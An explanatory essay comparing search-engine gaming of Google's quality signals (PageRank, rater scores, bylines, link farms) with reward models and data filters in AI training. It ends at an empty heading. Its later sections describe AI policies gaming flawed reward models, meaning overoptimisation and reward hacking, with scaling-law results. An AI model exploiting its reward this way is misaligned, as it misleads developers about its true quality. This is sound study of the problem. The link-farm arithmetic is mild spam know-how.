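# What two decades of gaming search quality signals predict about reward models that score expertise

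## Search rankings, reward models and data filters: what each one scores

A web search engine answers a query with an ordered list of pages. Since the late 1990s the large engines, Google above all, have tried to place pages by knowledgeable and honest writers near the top. An engine cannot observe expertise or honesty, but it can count the links to a page, look for the query's words in the title, or record how long visitors stay. A measurable feature of a page, a site or a user's response is a ranking signal when the engine uses it to order results. A signal that stands in for expertise is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the quality one cares about. That quality, here the expertise and truthfulness of a text, is the true quality.

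Publishers earn money from visitors, so they study the signals that search engines use to rank pages. Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of changing pages or their surroundings so that the pages rank higher, whether or not they become more useful. A publisher games a proxy by raising its score without raising true quality to match.

Developers of AI language models now score text in similar ways at two points. They use data filters to choose which web documents a model learns from, and reward models to grade the answers it produces later in training. Search engines have relied on proxies for expertise for more than two decades, while people who profit from higher scores have tried to raise them. How much that experience predicts about AI depends first on what each system scores and who is trying to raise the score.

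### How a search engine combines its signals

Much of what outsiders know about Google's ranking comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case about search. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) that Google narrows down pages in stages. Its crawlers find trillions of pages, and hundreds of billions enter the index, the database it searches. For each query, it retrieves tens of thousands of pages and uses lightweight scoring to cut them to several hundred. It then uses its most thorough scoring functions to choose the ten or so that the user sees.

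Nayak spoke of several hundred signals. The most basic are the words on the page and where they occur. Others include the links between pages, the text of those links, the page's age and the user's location. Google's traditional approach resembled Okapi BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by how often the query words occur on it, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the page's length.

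The signals build on one another. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its opinion on remedies, compared a top-level signal to a pyramid: raw signals such as click counts sit at the base, feed into composite signals, and end in a few top-level scores that produce the page's final score. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a trial exhibit, gives the arithmetic. Each top-level signal is a linear combination of the logarithms of raw signals:

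top-level signal = w₁ log s₁ + w₂ log s₂ + …

Under this formula, doubling a raw signal adds the same amount (w log 2) whether the page began with ten units of it or ten thousand. The call notes also describe each signal's effect on ranking as monotonic, so it always pushes in one direction. A publisher who can raise a favourable signal without changing the others will improve the page's ranking, or at worst leave it unchanged, until Google changes the formula.

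Two of the top-level scores matter most for expertise. Topicality measures how well a page fits the query and is based on links, body text and clicks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). Quality, which Google's engineers write as Q*, is their measure of trustworthiness. It is largely static and depends mostly on the site rather than the query. One of its inputs is PageRank, Google's original link-based score. Kim started the page quality team around 2008, when content farms (publishers that mass-produce cheap pages to meet search demand) were paying students 50 cents an article.

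Kim described almost all the signals as hand-crafted. For most of them, engineers run a regression on data such as page content, user clicks and labels from human raters, then set the curves and thresholds themselves. They do this so they know which part to fix when results go wrong. Since 2015 Google has added deep-learning models, chiefly RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed. Nayak testified that Google uses their outputs as additional signals in the ranking function and balances them against the others.

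### Quality raters and what Google does with their scores

Quality raters are people paid by a search engine to grade pages or results by written guidelines. Nayak said about 16,000 worked for Google. Each reads a 160-page public document and takes a test on it. In a typical task, as Google describes it, raters receive a sample of perhaps a few hundred queries and see the results from both the current system and a proposed change. Under the guidelines, they are supposed to weigh experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust (E-E-A-T), among other things.

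Google combines the grades into an information satisfaction (IS) score from 0 to 100, which reflects both relevance and the reliability of sources. Nayak told the judge that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. The version at issue in the trial covers the top five positions and weights them 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, so the first result carries about 44 percent of the weight.

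Google has far more data from users' clicks, but Nayak called clicks a misleading measure of quality. People click on sensational headlines that lead to poor pages, and when Google makes small improvements to page quality, the results of its live experiments tend to be slightly worse.

Google says that raters' grades do not directly affect rankings. Tucker (2023), of the company's search quality team, wrote that "their ratings don't directly influence ranking". Google makes the same point in its general guide to Search, and its overview of the guidelines describes the ratings as a way to measure how well its systems work. Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, said in a statement quoted by Southern in *Search Engine Journal* that Google does not rate pages to decide where they should rank. According to the SEO consultant Marie Haynes, Sullivan went further in 2018 when someone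 asked whether Google used rater data for machine learning, replying "We don't use it that way" in a tweet that has since disappeared.

Nayak testified that RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed all learn from logs of queries and clicks and from "the human-rated scores". According to his cross-examination in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Google first trains RankBrain on queries and clicks, then fine-tunes it (trains it further) on IS data, a smaller and more specific set. Rater data alone would not be enough to train RankBrain. Google trains RankEmbed BERT, the later version of RankEmbed, in the same two steps.

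In *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), the plaintiffs' expert listed six ranking components that Google trains or tunes on rater scores, using a table adapted from a defence exhibit. Even for Navboost, which records what users click, Google sets the parameters of some functions by trying to maximise IS ratings. Two years later the court found that the RankEmbed models rely on "two main sources of data", search logs and raters' scores.

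So rater scores do train ranking models. The public statements remain literally true because they include the word "directly", and a rater's grade for a page does not set that page's position. Models learn from the grades what raters tend to approve, then score pages that no rater has seen. Sullivan's 2018 reply, if Haynes reports it correctly, is much harder to reconcile with the testimony, though the testimony does not establish when the practice began.

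Google's own expert had measured Google's lead over Microsoft's Bing at 3.9 IS points. Oard also argued that the real gap was smaller, because Google trains on IS and Bing does not, so part of the lead reflected fit to the measure. Oard called this "teaching to the test". The slides did not estimate how much smaller the gap was, and Oard was appearing for the side that wanted a smaller gap. The reasoning still holds, because a score that helps to train a system is no longer an independent check on it.

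Google's engineers knew the score had limits. Internal documents in Oard's slides call it "an approximation of user utility" and warn that raters may not understand technical queries. The plaintiffs' lawyer asked Nayak about another document, which contrasts users who may have years of experience with a topic and raters who have a few minutes to grasp it. Nayak accepted that a high IS might not mean quality for a particular user, but pointed to experiments in which people searched more as IS improved. Those experiments concern usefulness across all users and don't show how well a rater with a few minutes can tell an expert page from one that only looks expert.

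### Reward models and the policies they train

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. In post-training, they adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions or write code. Researchers and developers working on the second stage call the model a policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing outputs, assigning a probability to every possible reply to a prompt.

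Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, so developers collect comparisons. A person, or another AI model, sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, r. The usual assumption, which goes back to work by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

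P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50 percent probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a reply's probability to 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as it can, by reducing the average loss over all comparisons, where the loss for each is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.05 if the model scores the chosen reply three points higher, and 3.05 if it scores the rejected reply three points higher.

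The formula for training a reward model uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every reply's score would change nothing, so a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. The formula also doesn't include whether a reply is true. The model learns whatever features of a reply predict the judges' choices, so its scores reflect accuracy only to the extent that the judges could recognise accurate replies and chose them.

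Training the policy then goes in a loop. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's internal weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with, so that the policy maximises the average of

r(prompt, reply) − β × (distance from the starting model)

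where β sets how much drift costs. The penalty is there because the reward model has seen only certain kinds of reply and can be badly wrong about others. Training against it for too long leads to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps climbing while true quality stalls or falls.

Some developers replace or supplement the learned score with a rubric reward. They write a list of criteria for a prompt, and an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade outputs) marks each one met or unmet. Suppose the rubric for a question about mixing two medicines has three criteria: naming the interaction (5 points), giving the dose at which it matters (3 points), and advising the reader to consult a pharmacist (2 points). A reply that meets the first and last scores 7 out of 10, and the policy trains on that score just as it would on r.

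### Data filters

A data filter is a rule or classifier that selects documents for a training corpus before the model is trained. Simple rules remove pages with very little text or many repeated lines. To build a classifier, developers collect documents they regard as good, such as encyclopedia articles or textbook passages, and train a small model to distinguish them from ordinary web pages. Alternatively, they have a large language model grade a sample of pages on a written scale and train the small model to predict those grades. Either way, the classifier gives every document a score, and the developers keep only the documents above a cut-off or sample them more often. The score depends only on the document, because there is no query.

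Google similarly scores the pages it crawls and tries to keep spam out of its search index. Nayak said that MUM, a language model Google introduced for search in 2021, was trained on "a high-quality subset of the web corpus". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google considered using click and query data to pretrain its Gemini models but decided against it because the benefit was not worth the cost.

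### The three settings side by side

| Setting | Who writes the text | Who scores it | What is scored | Who gains from a high score | How often the writer can test the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Publishers, often with SEO advice | The engine's ranking systems, which learn partly from raters and clicks | A page and its site, for a given query | The publisher, through visitors and advertising | Repeatedly but slowly: the publisher changes a page, waits, and sees its rank but never its score |
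| Reward model | The policy | A reward model, or an LLM judge with a rubric | One reply to one prompt | No outside author; training makes high-scoring replies more likely | At every training step, with the exact score each time |
| Data filter | Web authors, mostly writing for other readers | A rule or classifier that the model's developer chose | A whole document, with no query | Usually not the author; the developer hopes for a better model | Almost never: the author hears nothing back, though anyone can run a filter that its developer has published |

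Publishers can learn what Google looks for from more than their rankings. Google publishes its rater guidelines, partly to show webmasters what it considers a good page, according to Nayak's testimony. In the 2025 call, Nayak also said that a few hundred query-result pairs would be enough to approximate certain signals. Google was then resisting an order to share data with rivals, so it had reason to make imitation sound easy, and the court judged its fear of imitation overstated.

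### Main changes in search, by date

- 1990s: keyword matching; engines rank pages largely by the query words they contain.
- 1998: PageRank; Google's founders score a page by the links that point to it.
- 2011: Panda; Google demotes sites with thin or low-quality content.
- 2012: Penguin; Google acts against sites that build artificial links.
- 2014: E-A-T; expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness become central to the rater guidelines.
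- 2022: the helpful content system; Google targets pages written mainly to attract search traffic.
- March 2024: new spam policies; Google names mass-produced content, reused expired domains and borrowed site reputation as abuses.
- 2026: further updates; Google continues to revise its core ranking and its defences against spam.

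## When a sign of expertise stays informative once it is rewarded

A sign can accompany expertise for years, then stop doing so soon after a search engine starts to reward it. Other signs remain much more reliable. Economists, computer scientists and AI researchers have all studied why, and their results lead to testable predictions about search and AI training.

### AltaVista and the omelet pages

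Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for arguing that advanced AI could be catastrophic, has used AltaVista, a leading search engine of the 1990s, to explain what might go wrong with an AI trained to write sentences that people rate highly.

Suppose a search engine for omelet recipes ranks pages by how often they contain the word "omelet". At first this works well, because pages that mention omelets a lot are usually about omelets. A few are collections of quotations about breaking eggs, and users scroll past them. Once the engine becomes popular, people selling Viagra discover that they can attract visitors by repeating "omelet" throughout their sales pages.

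Among pages that people had written for reasons other than ranking, those that used the word more often were more likely to contain the recipe. But of all the pages someone could write, the ones that repeat the word most contain no recipe, and nobody had a reason to write those until the search engine rewarded them. Yudkowsky worries that an AI system trained on human ratings also searches through possible texts for high scores, and may search harder than any human writer.

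He makes the point precisely by splitting the score U into true quality V and an error D, so that U = V + D. Selecting for a high U selects for both parts. If V and D are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then

expected V, given a score of u = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(D))

When true quality and error both have variance 1, an item scoring 3 has an expected true quality of 1.5, and error accounts for the rest. When the error variance is 10 instead, an item scoring 11 has an expected true quality of only 1. The second item's score is further above the mean (3.3 standard deviations, against 2.1), but its true quality is probably lower.

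Both items are still better than average. Under these assumptions, expected quality always rises with the score, so an engine that chose the top scorer from ever larger pools would keep finding better pages, although they would not be as good as their scores suggested. Harder selection does damage only if errors are larger or more common among the items it reaches. The pages stuffed with "omelet" are an example. They exist because publishers responded to the score, and the calculation leaves out that response.

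### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The search examples below are illustrations.

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. The most-linked page on a topic is probably good, but it probably also had some luck, such as an early mention on a popular site.
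- Extremal: at extreme values the proxy relates to quality differently than it does in the ordinary range. Longer articles about a disease may tend to be more thorough, while the longest page in the whole index is a raw database dump.
- Causal: the evaluator intervenes, and the intervention breaks the link between proxy and quality. An engine notices that expert sites usually have author biographies and advises every site to add one. The sites comply in good faith, and biographies stop distinguishing experts although no page has become more accurate.
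- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy, as the Viagra sellers did.

Any imperfect measure has regressional error, but if the noise is well behaved, this error only makes the top-scoring result worse than it looks. Extremal effects can turn a gain into a loss without anyone intending it. Manheim and Garrabrant offer simple models and no measurements, so we can't learn from their categories how large each effect is. They also note that the effects often occur together. Keyword stuffing, for example, is adversarial in motive and extremal in how it defeats the keyword count.

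### Signals that cost non-experts more

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence gave a condition under which a signal stays informative even when everyone knows it is rewarded. Frankel and Kartik (2019) state the general form in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, which is that raising the signal by a given amount must take less money or effort for people of higher quality. There is then an equilibrium in which the observer can infer each person's quality exactly from the signal.

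The size of the reward also matters when a signal is yes-or-no. Suppose a good ranking is worth $1,000 a month to a site, and a credential costs an expert $300 a month and a non-expert $3,000. Only experts will get the credential. If the ranking becomes worth $5,000, non-experts will find the credential worth paying for too. If someone starts selling convincing fakes for $5, non-experts will find those worth buying even at the original $1,000. To separate the two groups, the credential has to cost non-experts more than experts, and the reward has to fall between the two costs. Signals that come in degrees stay informative more easily because experts can go further than non-experts find worthwhile.

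Spence's argument assumes that the signal is easier to produce for people of higher quality. Frankel and Kartik point out that this assumption fails when people also differ in how good they are at gaming the signal. A high score might then belong to an excellent site or to a mediocre one with a skilled SEO team.

A doctor's byline is easy to fake, so it can quickly lose its value as a sign of expertise. Publishers have invented authors, but the figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose 20 percent of health sites are expert, and 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the others show a doctor's byline. Out of 1,000 sites, 180 expert sites and 80 others have one, so a site with a byline has a 69 percent chance of being expert. That chance falls as the other sites begin to forge bylines.

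| Share of other sites with a byline | Expert sites with a byline | Other sites with a byline | Chance that a site with a byline is expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 22.5% | 180 | 180 | 50% |
| 50% | 180 | 400 | 31% |
| 90% | 180 | 720 | 20% |

In the last row, a site with a byline has a 20 percent chance of being expert, the same as a site picked at random, even though no site's expertise has changed. Most of the drop comes early, and the chance is already down to 50 percent when fewer than a quarter of the non-expert sites have a byline. If every non-expert site forged one, the chance would fall to 18 percent, and a byline would become slight evidence against expertise. A search engine that still gave bylines positive weight would then be favoring non-expert sites.

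### When scoring leads to real improvement

A site without a doctor could also respond by hiring one. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when a scoring rule leads people to improve and when it leads them to game it. In the paper's model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees and scores only the features those actions produce.

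Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. The student can study, which raises both scores, or can cheat on the test or copy the homework, each of which raises only one. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both scores, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Cheating and copying are each the quickest way to raise one score, but matching an hour of study takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in all. If the teacher gives the test and homework equal weight, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies. If the teacher counts only the test, an hour of cheating adds 3 points and an hour of study adds 2, so the student cheats.

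If cheating and copying instead add 5 points an hour, the student can match the scores from an hour of study in 48 minutes and use the other 12 to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, as long as higher scores never lower the grade, no weighting can then get a rational student to study at all. They also prove that when no such substitution saves effort, some simple weighted sum of the features will produce the behaviour the evaluator wants.

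Kleinberg and Raghavan apply the same reasoning to restaurants on a review site. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both its ratings and its visitor numbers. The site can encourage better food by counting both, provided that faking both takes more effort than cooking well. Google's top-level signals are weighted sums, which are close to the kind of rule that Kleinberg and Raghavan found sufficient, so the form of Google's formula is probably not the obstacle. The effort needed to fake the whole set of signals, compared with earning them, matters more. Anything that makes faking easier can shift people from improving to gaming, even if the rule stays the same.

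The proof assumes that the evaluator knows how much each action adds to each feature, and that agents know the rule and respond optimally. Search engines and publishers know much less. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) loosens some of these assumptions by covering agents who do not fully understand the scoring rule or how their actions affect it. Kleinberg and Raghavan do not think an evaluator can rely on keeping the rule secret, because people can learn about it from the decisions it produces.

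The theorem does not cover language models in training, which have no budget of effort in this sense. The closest equivalent is how easily training produces each kind of change in the model's replies. If a more confident tone is easier to produce than a more accurate answer and earns as much reward, then by analogy we would expect training to produce the confident tone.

### Why an engine should underweight a manipulable signal

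Often an engine has to use a signal that it knows publishers can manipulate. Frankel and Kartik asked how much weight it should give such a signal, with search ranking as one of their applications. In their model each site has a true relevance η and a gaming ability γ, which covers both its skill at SEO and its willingness to use it. The engine observes a single number x and gives the site a score Y:

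x = η + mβγ

Y = βx + β₀

The engine chooses the weight β and the constant β₀, and m measures how easy the signal is to manipulate. If β is zero, nobody games the signal and x equals true relevance. As β rises, x depends more on gaming ability.

Suppose m and both variances equal 1, and relevance is uncorrelated with gaming ability. A naive engine estimates β from data collected before it rewards x. In that data x matches relevance perfectly, so the engine sets β to 1. Sites respond, and the engine lowers β when it re-estimates the relationship. With repeated re-estimation, β can settle at about 0.68, the value that fits the data it produces, but the most accurate ranking comes from a β of about 0.59.

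The reason is that 0.68 is the best fit to the current data, so a slightly lower weight barely worsens the fit. It also leads sites to game a little less, which makes x more informative, and this gain is larger than the loss in fit. However, the engine has to keep the lower weight. Once it has set the weight at 0.59 and sites game less, the best fit to the new data will be 0.74, and if the engine raises the weight to match, the manipulation will return.

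In this example, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴ when the engine chooses β₀ well. The naive weight gives an error of 1.00, which is no better than ignoring the signal. Re-estimating the weight reduces the error to 0.32, and deliberately underweighting the signal, as in the theorem, reduces it by about another 9 percent, to 0.29. Most of the gain therefore comes from accounting for the manipulation at all. The best weight falls towards zero as the signal becomes easier to manipulate or the stakes grow.

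Frankel and Kartik's result depends on treating all manipulation as waste, which Kleinberg and Raghavan do not do. If a larger reward led publishers to hire real experts, underweighting would discourage that too. Frankel and Kartik also assume linear rules, sites that know the rule, and an engine whose objective includes relevance but not gaming ability. Some evaluators might reasonably value both, such as a college that values the ability to prepare for a test. Frankel and Kartik show that their conclusion can reverse if the evaluator values gaming ability enough.

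Google's engineers set many curves by hand, so they can deliberately underweight a signal, but ordinary reward-model training has no such step. By analogy, a reward model fitted once to ordinary replies resembles the naive engine, and one that developers keep refitting to the policy's latest replies moves towards the 0.68.

### How far a policy can go before quality falls

None of these models quantifies how much optimisation a reward model can withstand. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth.

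The gold model picked the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of those choices to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the policy's replies had really improved.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies and the proxy picks its favourite, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. The other method, reinforcement learning, is the usual training loop, which does change it. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

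KL = average of log (new probability of a reply / old probability of that reply)

The average runs over replies from the new policy. If nothing has changed, the KL divergence is zero. If the policy drops half of its replies, by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest, it is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n it is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, so n = 1,000 gives about 6 and n = 60,000 gives about 10. KL divergence grows roughly like the square of a distance, so Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of its square root, d. With the starting policy's gold score set at zero, they found:

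best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α is the rate at which optimisation helps, and β is how quickly that help runs out. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Setting each curve's derivative to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
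|---|---|---|
| Gold score peaks at d = | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score returns to zero at d = | α / β | e^(α/β) |
| KL divergence at that point, relative to the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

For illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at d = 2, which takes about 147 samples per prompt. The whole gain would disappear only at about 24 million samples, so in this case sampling is more likely to waste effort than to do serious harm. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy because each step builds on the previous one.

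Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, so quality took longer to decline. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance.

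They interpreted α as reflecting regressional Goodhart and β as reflecting mostly extremal Goodhart. They argued that independent, normally distributed noise can't make the gold score fall, as in the calculation above, so something else must cause the fall. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the curves might break down for stronger models.

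The gold model is also a proxy. If it scored confident answers higher, a policy that became more confident and less accurate would have counted as improving. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. For expertise, that gap may be the larger problem, because raters have little time to check a technical answer. The curves measure how far one model's scores diverge from another's, so they probably understate the loss of accuracy.

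### What later work has changed

The experiment is four years old and its policies had only 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, but the rise and fall has since appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges the results. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found a rise and fall in best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Those problems have correct answers, so the decline there can't be an artifact of a gold model.

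Researchers disagree about whether the fall is inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point for best-of-n and similar methods. Quality can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the fall "a structural guarantee", which is too strong given these other possibilities.

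Whether true quality rises before it falls, or falls from the start, depends on where the reward model makes its mistakes. Wahi (2026) calculated an example with only five possible outputs in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. When the reward model overrated two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n raised true quality from 0.31 to about 0.68 before it fell towards 0.10. When the reward model overrated the most common output, which was also poor, quality fell from the start. Wahi also showed that a policy can move further from its starting point and be less exposed to errors, so KL divergence alone does not measure the risk.

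The amount of human feedback now has a clearer role. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Both their theory and their experiments suggest that

largest achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. More data raises the ceiling, but slowly: ignoring constants, 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raise it by about 40 percent. They tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and did not train a policy.

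Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference to overoptimisation, but they tested only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this result with earlier evidence that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards more, reaching higher proxy scores and lower true ones. The effect of policy size is still an open question, and the answer matters a good deal for how far the older curves apply to current models.

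More accurate reward models may not help either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered at once. But policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight settings. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79 percent accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82 percent.

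The gold model also answered without reasoning first, which may have favoured judges that did the same. When a different model compared a sample of the stories, policies trained by the non-reasoning judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to show a difference. So the experiment doesn't establish that reasoning makes a judge worse, but it gives some reason to doubt that accuracy on a fixed test shows how well a judge will train a policy. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

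### Predictions to check against search and AI training

1. Signs that non-experts can produce as cheaply as experts should lose most of their information soon after someone rewards them. Signs that cost non-experts more should last longer. A cheap sign that stayed informative through years of reward would count against the theory.
2. A sign can fail while the scoring rule stays the same, if faking becomes cheaper or the reward grows. In search, gaming should therefore be worst on topics where a visitor is worth the most money.
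3. Rewarding several signs together should produce some real improvement when honest work raises all of them and a faker has to pay for each one separately. Rewarding a single sign that is easy to fake should produce little.
4. When an engine cuts the weight of a manipulated signal, that signal should become more informative. If the engine then restores the weight, the manipulation should return.
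5. As a policy trains against a flawed reward model, true quality should often peak while the score is still rising. The peak should come later with larger reward models and more comparisons. If regressional error were the only problem, quality would fall short of the score but would not decline.
6. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary replies should be a poor guide to how well it holds up in training, because training seeks out the unusual replies that it misjudges.
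7. Data filters should suffer less from adversarial gaming than search engines do, since most authors never learn their scores. The exception would be a filter that rewards the same features as a search engine, because publishers already have a reason to produce those.

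## Approval by others: links, clicks and user votes

An approval signal is another person's choice that a scoring system counts as evidence of quality. Examples include a link from one website to another, a click on a search result, and a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. Approval looks harder to fake than the words on a page, because the publisher has to get other people to act, and some of them may know the subject well.

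Links, clicks and user votes come from people who know different amounts about what they are approving. Someone who links to a page has usually read it, while someone who clicks on a search result has seen only a title and a short extract. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer has read it, but often asked the question because they did not know the answer. If approval measures expertise only where the approvers can recognise it, these differences should matter more than the number of approvals.

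### How PageRank counts links

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, described PageRank with two Stanford colleagues in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998). They presented it as a mechanical way to measure the human interest and attention that pages receive. In a common form, the formula is:

PageRank of a page = c × (sum of PageRank ÷ number of links, over all pages that link to it) + (1 − c) / N

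PageRank models a surfer who follows a random link on the current page with probability c, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends on it. If every page has at least one outgoing link, the average PageRank is 1/N, where N is the number of pages on the web.

A link is worth more when the page it comes from has a high PageRank and links to few other pages. A page with 100 times the average PageRank and 20 links adds 4.25 times the average (0.85 × 100 / 20) to the PageRank of each page it links to.

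Page, Brin and their colleagues thought that commercial interests would find PageRank very hard to manipulate, because a page needed a link from an important page, or links from many unimportant ones, to get a high ranking. At worst, they expected people to buy links on important sites, and they thought the cost would keep this under control.

The formula's weak point is its last term, which gives every new page a little PageRank from the surfer's random jumps. The page's owner can pass most of that on to any other page by linking to it, so a publisher who needs links from many unimportant pages can create those pages.

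### The arithmetic of a link farm

A link farm is a group of pages that someone builds to raise the PageRank of one target page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best way to arrange one. Suppose k boosting pages each link only to the target, the target links back to all of them, and nobody else links to the farm. Then:

target = ck × (one boosting page) + (1 − c)/N

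one boosting page = c × target / k + (1 − c)/N

Substituting the second line into the first gives:

target = (ck + 1)(1 − c) / (N(1 − c²))

With c = 0.85 and 1,000 boosting pages, the target's PageRank is about 460/N, or 460 times the average. Without the links back from the target to the boosting pages, it would be only about 128 times the average, because the surfer would leave the farm after reaching the target.

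The farm's 1,001 pages together have exactly as much PageRank as 1,001 average pages, but the target has 460 times the average and each boosting page has about half the average. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement gives the target more, although the target does equally well if it links back to only some of the boosting pages.

How high a page would rank with 460 times the average PageRank depends on how unequally PageRank is distributed. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, computed PageRank for 31 million whole sites, rather than individual pages, from AltaVista's index. The 86 highest-ranked sites held 5 percent of all PageRank, which works out at about 18,000 times the average each. The next 665 sites also held 5 percent, or about 2,300 times the average each. By the farm formula, a spammer would need roughly 39,000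 boosting sites to join the first group and about 5,000 to join the second.

Spammers can do better by cooperating. If two farms, each with 1,000 boosting pages, link their targets to each other and remove the targets' links back to the boosting pages, each target's score rises from 460 to 851 times the average, and the boosting pages' scores fall by the same total amount.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote that spammers already used all these techniques widely. But according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques*, good link spammers no longer connected their pages to one another and simply collected links from as many pages as possible. That criticism applies to the structure of link farms but not to the calculation of their benefit, because a spammer still gains from each link wherever it comes from.

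### Comment spam and paid links

A link from someone else's site can be worth many boosting pages. In the farm formula, a link that passes on as much PageRank as the average page holds has the same effect on the target as adding 6.7 boosting pages. If a news site's page has 1,000 times the average PageRank and 50 links, each link passes on 20 times the average and is worth about 133 boosting pages.

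Spammers therefore went after links on sites they did not own. Gyöngyi and colleagues described how spammers posted addresses on unmoderated message boards, so that a respectable site linked to spam without its owner choosing to. Other spammers built what the paper calls honey pots, pages that copied something useful, such as Unix documentation, and also contained hidden links to spam. People then linked to these pages in good faith.

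In 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft began to support a "nofollow" label, which site owners could attach to links they did not want to count as endorsements. This helped with comment spam, since a blog could label every link in its comments automatically. It did less about paid links, because sellers had little reason to use a label that removed the ranking benefit buyers were paying for.

Paid links also fail Spence's condition, under which a signal lasts if it is harder for non-experts to get than for experts. An expert site may earn links more easily than a low-quality one because people want to cite it. But when links are for sale, both sites pay the same price, and whichever makes more money per visitor can afford more links. The cost that Page and Brin relied on limits how many links people buy, but it does not ensure that the buyers are experts.

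### TrustRank and Penguin

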